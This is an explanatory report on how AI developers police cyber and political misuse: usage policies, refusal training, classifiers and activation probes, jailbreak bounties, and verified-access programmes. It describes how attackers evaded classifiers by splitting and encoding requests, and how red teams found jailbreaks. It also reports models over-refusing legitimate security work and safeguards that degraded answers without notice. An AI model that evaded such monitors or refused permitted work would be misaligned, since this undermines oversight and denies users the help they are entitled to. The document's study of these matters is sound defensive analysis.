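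Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a new model with. If attackers can already download something equally capable, another release gives them little, while researchers and defenders still gain from having more choice. The argument for release is weaker when a model would be the first open one with a new level of hacking ability, because attackers would gain that ability before most organisations had prepared for it. Delaying the release of the weights by a few months could preserve most of the long-term benefits and give defenders time to fix the flaws the model can find. The delay achieves much less if a competitor publishes a similar model in the meantime.

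## Usage policies and the problem of dual use

A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is a developer's list of the things customers may not do with its models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 different prohibitions. All 30 banned breaking the law. The most common specific bans were on harassment and on misinformation or disinformation, each in 26 policies, while 21 policies banned harm to children. Klyman suggests that some developers may be responding more to political and reputational risk than to any assessment of harm.

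### What a policy does

Developers make a policy legally binding by including it in their terms of service or, for an open-weight model, in the licence. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds everyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use Claude through a cloud company or inside another firm's app. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the customer, or limit or close the account. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a slower process, in which Google notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict their accounts after repeated violations.

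A contract is little use against a criminal who signed up under a false name, because the company cannot find them to sue. But the contract lets the company close the account without proving that anyone committed a crime. Klyman expects policies to restrain businesses more than individuals, because businesses worry about legal risk.

Developers also use the policy's categories to train models and classifiers, so a flaw in the policy can carry over into the model. Klyman gives several examples. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse certain requests that broke its policy, and the risks that Meta addressed in Llama 2's safety training matched the prohibitions in its licence. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for excessive refusals, it looked for harmless prompts that the model had mistaken for policy violations.

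Strict rules also hinder people who test safeguards. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires permission before anyone tries to jailbreak its models. Klyman cites a review that found that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption.

### Anthropic's four cyber categories

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Fable 5 model into four categories and trains its classifiers to tell them apart.

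| Category | Example | Anthropic's reason | Intended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Turning a software flaw into a working exploit | Dangerous, but routine for authorised testers | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Mostly helps defenders | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
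| Benign use | Installing security fixes | Improves security with almost no chance of abuse | Allow |

Some prohibited activities have legitimate uses. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading security products and copying data out of a network. It still blocks requests for help with these techniques because real attackers often use them and the potential harm is high.

For high-risk dual use, Anthropic writes that the difference between legitimate and harmful work is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Fable 5's classifiers usually cannot determine a user's identity or authorization, so they block some work that Anthropic's policy permits. The policy allows people to test systems that they own, whose owner has agreed, or that are covered by a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. A hired tester whose request Fable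 5 blocks has not broken any rule and can apply for looser safeguards through a verification programme.

The boundary between high and low risk depends partly on what other companies' models can do. Searching for a software flaw is high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and low-risk if they could. As with open-weight releases, withholding help that attackers can get elsewhere mainly hurts defenders. Anthropic therefore has to keep adjusting the boundary as rival models improve. The rule is also hard to apply because a classifier that reads only the request has to estimate how hard an undiscovered flaw will be to find.

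Low-risk activities can still help an attacker, as when scanning public systems forms a normal part of reconnaissance. But installing fixes or studying for a security qualification gives an attacker almost nothing, so Anthropic treats any block on such requests as a probable false positive.

Fraud that involves no malware or other hacking falls outside all four categories. Separate classifiers cover some of the activities that Anthropic leaves out of this scheme.

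### Authorization in other companies' rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban breaking into or damaging another person's system, including through "malicious or abusive cyber activity". The more precise Cyber Abuse Policy applies to customers OpenAI has approved for Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity products. It covers dual-use work done "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization".

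Malicious intent, lack of authorization, or exceeding authorization is enough on its own to break the rule. An administrator who sabotages the payroll system has authorization but malicious intent. A hobbyist who probes a bank's website to warn the bank means well but has no authorization. A tester hired to examine a website who moves on to the company's email server has exceeded the authorization given. A model might receive the same commands in each case as in a legitimate test.

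Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates phishing, malware or the disruption of computer services. Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, but the policy does not mention the system owner's permission. A security tester therefore depends on Google's discretion, whereas Anthropic's policy exempts authorised testing in advance.

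Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, which applies to an open-weight model, bans creating malware or doing anything else that could disable or overburden a computer system. The clause does not mention authorization, but it comes under a general ban on breaking the law or violating other people's rights, so a tester with the system owner's permission could reasonably argue that it does not apply.

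Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* also requires users to follow a usage policy. Even if a developer learned of a violation, it might have no legal basis for enforcing such a licence, because, as Klyman notes, it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. The open-weight developers in Klyman's sample listed more prohibitions on average than the closed ones (24.5 compared with 20), possibly because a prohibition places little burden on a developer that cannot enforce it.

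Some open-weight models come with no binding restrictions on use. Meta released one, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that Klyman classes as having no use restrictions. The model's page, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, refers to a usage policy and recommends additional guardrails, but Apache 2.0 does not require users to follow the policy or add the guardrails. The files on that page had about 137,000 downloads in one month.

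### Political messages

Suppose someone asks a model for an article arguing that a city should cancel a planned toll bridge, and every fact in the article is correct. If a residents' association publishes it under its own name, this is ordinary campaigning. If a ferry company pays for it and publishes it in the name of a fictitious residents' association, it is covert propaganda. If someone publishes it under the name of a real engineer who has never seen it, it is impersonation.

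The text is identical in all three cases, so a rule about an article's subject or accuracy cannot separate them. The rule has to depend on whether someone is deceiving readers about who is speaking or paying. Real campaigns also use genuine material, as when the International Burke Institute displayed real scholarship to make a Russian influence operation look respectable.

Anthropic's policy takes this approach. It bans fake personas that mislead people about where a message comes from, hidden sponsorship of content meant to sway opinion, and networks of supposedly independent sites that conceal a common source. It also bans building or selling tools for such campaigns. The ban on tools would cover the Istanbul company that sold access to a platform for running fake accounts, even if the company had never written a post itself.

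In 2024 Klyman found that nine developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, explicitly banned political uses such as campaigning and lobbying, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that Anthropic later replaced its blanket ban with restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) dates the revised policy to 15 September that year.

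OpenAI still bans political campaigning and lobbying, so even the genuine residents' association could not use ChatGPT to write its campaign article. One practical advantage of the ban is that investigators can often recognise campaign material without finding out who paid for it. However, the ban mostly affects honest campaigners, such as a small association that loses cheap help with writing, because covert operators can ignore it or describe the article as a school essay. OpenAI may then still need to know the context, since the same article could be homework, journalism or campaigning.

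Google bans misleading claims about government or democratic processes when someone makes them "in order to deceive". A truthful article from a fake association would not clearly break that rule, though it might break Google's general ban on deceptive actions. Meta's Llama 3 policy bans disinformation, impersonation without consent, and fake online engagement such as fake reviews.

Rules about deception are also hard to apply to a dissident who invents a persona to avoid arrest, because the persona misleads readers about the source of a message. Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, but does not mention people who need to hide their identity for safety.

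A provider can avoid judging users' motives by restricting how they distribute AI-written content. Klyman quotes a rule from the Israeli developer AI21 Labs against posting such content without human intervention on any public site where more than 100 people might see it. The rule would prohibit a program that publishes fake news on a schedule, but also one that posts accurate weather forecasts.

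### Whether safety is a property of the model

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that developers cannot prevent misuse just by improving models. Whether an output causes harm usually depends on how someone uses it, and a malicious user can hide the intended use from the model. The model must then either help everyone who makes the same request or refuse them all.

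Phishing is a clear example of dual use. A phishing email may only tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model never receives. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would also have to refuse to write ordinary business emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about disinformation. A propagandist could misuse even a model that never wrote anything false, by having it summarise real news stories and adding misleading context afterwards. They cite research on social media which found that accurate but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as in email scanners.

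A case from OpenAI supports their point. Korean-language accounts that the company linked to malware development had also asked for help with browser extensions, cryptocurrency software and a sample privacy policy for Apple's App Store. Many honest programmers could have made the same requests.

The argument is weaker for requests that are harmful in nearly any setting. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the user plans to do with it. Ransomware is a less clear case, because a company might want to test its backups against a realistic attack, but a model can refuse to write it without inconveniencing many honest people.

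A simple inequality shows when refusing makes sense:

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *B*

where *q* is the share of such requests that come from people who would misuse the answer, *H* is the extra harm caused by giving one of them the answer, and *B* is what an honest user loses from a refusal. The figures below are invented.

| Request | *q* | *H* | *B* | Average harm prevented | Average benefit lost | Better choice |
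|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email | 0.01% | $1,000 | $1 | $0.10 | $1 | Answer |
| Ransomware | 80% | $10,000 | $200 | $8,000 | $40 | Refuse |
| Exploit, anonymous user | 10% | $10,000 | $500 | $1,000 | $450 | Refuse |
| Exploit, verified tester | 1% | $10,000 | $500 | $100 | $495 | Answer |

Refusing ransomware requests is the better choice even though the model cannot identify who is asking. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of trade-off for intimate images. They first listed non-consensual images as another exception to their argument, but withdrew the example because a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented. They still think it worthwhile for a model to refuse all requests for nudes.

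Refusing to write ransomware does not entirely solve the problem, however, because much of what ransomware does is ordinary programming. Backup and privacy software, for example, also encrypts files. If an attacker splits the job into separate requests, each one looks much more like the business email.

In the last two rows, the request is the same, but a provider that has checked the tester's identity and work has reason to expect a lower *q*. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about models, and a provider can have much more information than its model. They say that judging an account after hundreds of requests is far easier than judging one request, partly because investigators may be able to compare the account's activity with a real attack. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around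 it or the setting where people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not call model training useless, so the two essays disagree less than their titles suggest.

AI agents also have more context than the chatbots of early 2024. An agent that breaks into a network, sorts the stolen files and drafts a ransom demand has strong evidence of a crime. Operators can still hide some of that evidence, as GTG-1002 did by claiming to run authorised tests. The model could not check whether the supposed clients had agreed to the tests.

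Identity checks cannot fully establish whether an activity is authorized. They can confirm that someone works for a real security company, but permission applies to a particular system for a limited time, and an employee of an honest company may exceed it. Someone can also steal a verified customer's login. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* asks applicants for identification and details of their professional work, but OpenAI says on the same page that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

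## Refusals and classifiers that block requests

Providers enforce their usage policies on individual requests through the model's trained refusals and through separate classifiers.

### Training a model to refuse

To teach a model to refuse, developers gather requests that their policy forbids and similar ones that it allows. They then reward the model for refusing the forbidden requests and helping with the others. The allowed requests matter because a model trained only on forbidden ones might learn to refuse anything that mentions hacking.

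OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two additions to this method for Astra, which was released in September 2026 and is the first model that OpenAI rates as "Critical" for its hacking ability. OpenAI built practice environments in which the model learns to avoid dangerous actions as well as dangerous answers. It also had other models write jailbreaks and trained Astra to resist them.

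Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A prompt that misleads the model about the task can get around the refusal, because the same model interprets the prompt and decides whether to help. Classifiers provide a separate judgement. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make the two less likely to fail on the same requests.

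### What a classifier reads

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains classifiers from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the rules might forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model with no training in refusal writes example requests and answers, some allowed and some forbidden. The researchers add translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques, then fine-tune a language model to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. When the policy changes, they can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

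The system had two classifiers. One read the user's request, and the other read only the answer. After each token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate crossed a threshold.

Some attackers exploited this division, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). They scattered a harmful request through harmless material, which hid it from the first classifier, and asked for the answer in coded language, which hid it from the second. The researchers replaced the first classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. The new classifier was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run than the old pair.

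A probe is a much cheaper classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. The simplest kind calculates

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations at the current token, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed *h*, so the probe adds very little work. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. A single odd token can produce a high score by chance, so they average the results over neighbouring tokens.

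Anthropic combined the two designs. A probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and the two count about equally in the final score. The researchers ran this system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The combination also worked better than a pair of ordinary classifiers, because a probe and a classifier are less likely to make the same mistakes.

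OpenAI uses activations similarly for higher-risk uses. If they suggest that Astra is about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the answer until another check either blocks it or lets it continue.

### What happens when Fable 5 blocks a request

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a weaker model (initially Claude Opus 4.8) and tells the user. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

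The fallback makes false positives less harmful, because an honest user still gets an answer from a capable model. However, an attacker also gets any help that Opus provides, so the classifiers can only keep attackers from using abilities that Fable has and Opus lacks.

Some of Fable's original safeguards took effect without notifying users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". The company apologised and switched to visible fallbacks. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), it explained that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses. Invisible safeguards can be narrower, with very few false positives, and Anthropic had chosen them to release the model quickly. But users who receive a worse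 answer without notice cannot tell whether a safeguard intervened or the model did badly, and they have no reason to report a false positive.

Anthropic has since tightened its cyber classifier and loosened its biology classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new cyber classifier that blocks one reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. In August the company narrowed the biology classifier, which had blocked nearly every biology question. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in tests. Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5. The launch figure of under 5% is therefore out of date.

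### Choosing the threshold

A classifier scores each request, and the provider sets the score at which the system blocks it. Lowering this threshold blocks more requests from attackers but also more from honest users.

Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a technique that gets only slightly past the classifier may unlock nothing but probably harmless requests.

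False positives can easily outnumber real detections, because most users are honest. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 950 malicious sessions and 19,980 honest ones, a total of 20,930. Only 4.5% of the flagged sessions are malicious. In general,

share of flagged sessions that are malicious = *r* × *m* / (*r* × *m* + *f* × (1 − *m*))

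where *m* is the share of all sessions that are malicious, *r* is the share of malicious sessions that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of honest sessions that it flags. The table adds two other thresholds, also with invented error rates.

| Threshold | Malicious sessions caught | Malicious sessions missed | Honest sessions flagged | Malicious share of flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
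| High | 800 | 200 | 1,998 (0.2%) | 28.6% |
| Middle | 950 | 50 | 19,980 (2%) | 4.5% |
| Low | 990 | 10 | 49,950 (5%) | 1.9% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 40 more malicious sessions but also flags 29,970 more legitimate ones, or about 750 for each extra detection. That may be acceptable if a flag only means that a slightly weaker model answers, but it would be unreasonable if every flag closed an account. A provider therefore needs much stronger evidence to ban a user than to switch them to a weaker model.

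In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off with a probe they built for Beam, a model made by their employer, Reflection AI. They chose two thresholds, which flagged at most 1% and 5% of the harmless sessions in a calibration set. They then tested the probe on 1,000 harmful cybersecurity requests and 750 harmless ones from a test of false refusals. Moving from the 1% threshold to the 5% threshold raised the share of harmful requests caught from 67.6% to 78.7%, and the share of harmless ones flagged from 2.0% to 5.7%.

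At the same lower threshold, the probe flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, even though a whole session has more chances to trigger a false alarm than a single request. The average false-alarm rate across all customers can therefore be low even when the classifier often flags the work of people in security.

The probe did better on long agent sessions like those in its training data. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages while flagging 5.4% of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the text instead of the activations, caught 72.7%. The comparison favours the probe, because the same AI judge labelled both the probe's training data and the test data.

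### Tests of the model alone

OpenAI tested Astra's own refusals by switching off the classifiers and giving it a fixed set of jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks about hacking, compared with 59.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because attacker models had written the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's methods.

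A refusal rate of 91.5% gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one jailbreak often resists similar ones. OpenAI therefore also ran tests in which the attacker could adapt over several turns, and counted Astra as successful only if it gave no harmful help across a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on these tests too.

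According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts assessed as higher risk, including most dual-use work that it normally allows. This limits the extra false positives to a group in which malicious users should be more common. The approach depends on OpenAI assessing accounts correctly, and an attacker who opens a new account may get the normal rules for a while.

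### Tests of the whole system

Alfano and colleagues measured how much protection a classifier adds to a model's refusals. They took attacks that an automated attacker had made on Beam and checked which successful ones their probe would have flagged. The share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, at least one successful attack still went unflagged. The attacker had also never faced the probe, so it had no chance to adapt to it.

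In a live test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a model guarded by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most forbidden requests in a subject. The participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

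That prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The impressive result in the human test came from the prototype, not from this version.

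Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers later found four universal jailbreaks for this generation of classifiers, which took an average of 27 hours to discover. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the newer system, which includes the probe. They found no universal jailbreak and only one serious vulnerability, defined as a technique that gets substantially detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. At the older system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four such vulnerabilities, so some of the improvement could be luck. Experts working outside the bounty programme also broke an intermediate version, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

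Even a successful jailbreak can make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science exam using two techniques that disguise requests and answers. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49.0% with the other. The researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce performance less.

All these tests by Anthropic's researchers concerned weapons, so they are weaker evidence about hacking. Much of a hacking agent's work looks like ordinary system administration, which means it may have less to disguise.

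Fable 5's tests covered hacking. Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. One of Anthropic's testing partners found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's single harmful requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

By 12 June, three days after launch, Amazon researchers had found a narrower technique. It got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report prompted the US government order that took the model offline. Anthropic replied that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including much weaker ones, and that the technique had reached only into the safety margin. If so, the technique is a poor example of dangerous misuse.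 It still shows a limit of the bounty, because a search for universal jailbreaks can miss narrow ones.

Four private companies tested Astra with its safeguards on, and OpenAI told them which layer had blocked each attempt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's automated search found new techniques that got Astra to help with exploits, and the company says it took measures against them. One part of that search used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class chips, and the attackers could read Astra's private reasoning, which ordinary users cannot. An outside attacker would probably need more effort to find the same techniques, though one working technique would be enough.

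Government testers have bypassed the safeguards on other systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI found ways around its early classifiers, including a universal jailbreak that led the company to redesign its safeguards. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI found a way past every system it had tested, although the best safeguards were taking longer to break. AISI has since developed an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

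Persistence also mattered in a study of Anthropic's models from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and used three AI judges to check apparent successes. Both models resisted most attacks. Disguising requests in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted after each failure. An expanded version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Fable 5.1 and required at least four of five AI judges to agree that an attack had worked.

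### How serious a jailbreak is

After the dispute over Amazon's report, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a scale for judging such findings. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic proposes scoring a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
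|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The technique works on more kinds of target or task |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and less skill with AI models |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

The sum of the scores determines the level. Reviewers can then raise it, for example if the jailbreak exposes a dangerous flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

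Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw that month, when no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been high. The gain from the same discovery today would be zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

Such a scale could help a developer decide which reported jailbreaks to fix first. But someone has to judge what other tools can do, and a developer has a commercial reason to find that a rival's model can do the same things as its own jailbroken model. The judgement can also change quickly. A jailbreak that exposes a unique ability could drop to CJS-0 once an open-weight model has the same ability, even though attackers would then be better equipped.

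### Blocked defensive work

Security researchers began complaining about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable within a day of its release. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who said Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, a brief from the security publication OODA Loop, reports that the limits hinder both network defenders and researchers who study attacks.

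Some of these blocks are errors and others are deliberate. Fable's policy allows people to read security news, so blocking a blog post is a false positive that a better classifier could avoid. For now, Anthropic does intend to block requests for working exploits. Deliberate restrictions like this can stop a lot of work. In OpenAI's results, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests for code proving that a flaw can be exploited when it had its standard safeguards, compared with 92% when it had the looser safeguards for vetted users. Defenders use such code to decide what to fix first.

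In response to the complaints, Anthropic acknowledged that the false positives were frustrating but said it had accepted them so that it could offer Fable's other abilities widely. It promised to refine the classifiers. OpenAI likewise expected Astra's safeguards to inconvenience users more at launch than it wanted in the long run. It warned that they might interrupt long-running tasks or work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

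These replies are reasonable for a temporary problem, and the narrower biology classifier shows that a provider can reduce false positives substantially. But better classifiers cannot help a tester whose request is identical to an attacker's.

### Harm that no single request reveals

OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine permitted steps from different sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. A user might ask for a list of the computers on a network, and separately for a program that compresses and copies files. System administrators need both every day, so a classifier sensitive enough to flag these requests would also flag a large share of ordinary IT work.

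A classifier can use earlier parts of the same conversation. The probe built by Alfano and colleagues keeps a summary of the session and updates it with every token. In one synthetic example, a user presented destroying a company's billing records as routine housekeeping. The probe did not flag the user's question about which systems were reachable, but it did flag the request to make the data unrecoverable, while Kimi K3 flagged neither.

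Long conversations make this harder. Every monitor that Alfano and colleagues tested became less accurate as the preceding text grew longer, though differences in content may explain part of the decline. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs fail to generalise to long ones. A single conversation also doesn't show what the user did in others. Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days partly to look for attacks spread over many requests.

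Political text is even harder to screen, because one request may contain the whole task and still show no sign of deception. Suppose one in 1,000 requests for campaign posts comes from a covert operation and reads exactly like the honest ones. A classifier would then block the same share of both groups, so to catch half of the covert requests it would have to block half of the honest ones. At any threshold, 99.9% of the requests it blocked would be honest. None of the classifiers Anthropic announced for Fable covers political persuasion.

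A model can refuse when the user reveals the purpose of a request, as ChatGPT did when a user asked it to plan the covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi. The Kenyan operator's instruction to make posts look spontaneous was a similar clue, but a more careful operator could leave out such an instruction.

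## Verified access to stronger cyber capabilities

A hired security tester and an attacker can send identical requests, so some providers also check who is asking. They give approved customers stronger models or looser safeguards.

### From structured access to Project Glasswing

The AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane set out the general idea in *Structured access* (2022), a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it private. The developer runs the model on its own servers and lets outsiders use it under restrictions, which they cannot remove because they don't have the weights. Most commercial AI services now work roughly this way. Verified access goes further by setting different restrictions for different customers.

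In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a whole model, Mythos Preview, through *Project Glasswing*. Only selected organisations could use it, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

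In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the strongest cyber tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 partners were at most about 0.1% of that number.

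Anthropic has since opened its Mythos models to many more people through a second scheme, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Until October 2026, this programme offered one level of access and covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, which all provide the same models, including recent Mythos ones, but differ in which safeguards Anthropic loosens. An independent researcher with a paid account can apply to use Mythos 5.2, a successor to the model that only about 50 organisations could use in April.

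### When a model becomes too capable for open sale

Some developers decide in advance how capable a model must be before it needs extra safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for hacking capability. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated High for hacking.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

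GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working exploits. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On that test, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

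OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then put Astra on general sale, but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview completely. In early June it said that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class. New classifiers made this possible partly by blocking a lot of legitimate work.

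A threshold written in advance makes it harder for a company to excuse a risky release afterwards. But someone still has to decide what counts as "many" systems or a "hardened" target, and OpenAI decides this for its own products. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model, to find more than 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel that could give an attacker extra privileges, as well as two V8 flaws that worked together. It still judged that the model had not improved enough on GPT-5.6 Sol to count as Critical.

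### Whether Anthropic overstated Mythos's abilities

Critics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it on a range of tests, and no cyber catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits and its ability to find flaws.

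Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some of the disagreement came from testers who had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much closer to GPT-5.5 than the version Anthropic gave its partners. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute also found a clear improvement, especially in attacks with many steps.

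The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

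Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws mattered, which saves people time. This supports restricting the model, because attackers most need the ability to build exploits, which Anthropic's own policy treats as high-risk. It also means defenders outside Glasswing could have started searching their software for flaws with models already on sale.

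### Getting access to Daybreak

OpenAI offers verified access through Daybreak. Applicants describe their organisation, its security skills and the defensive work it wants to do. A company's administrator must submit its application. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

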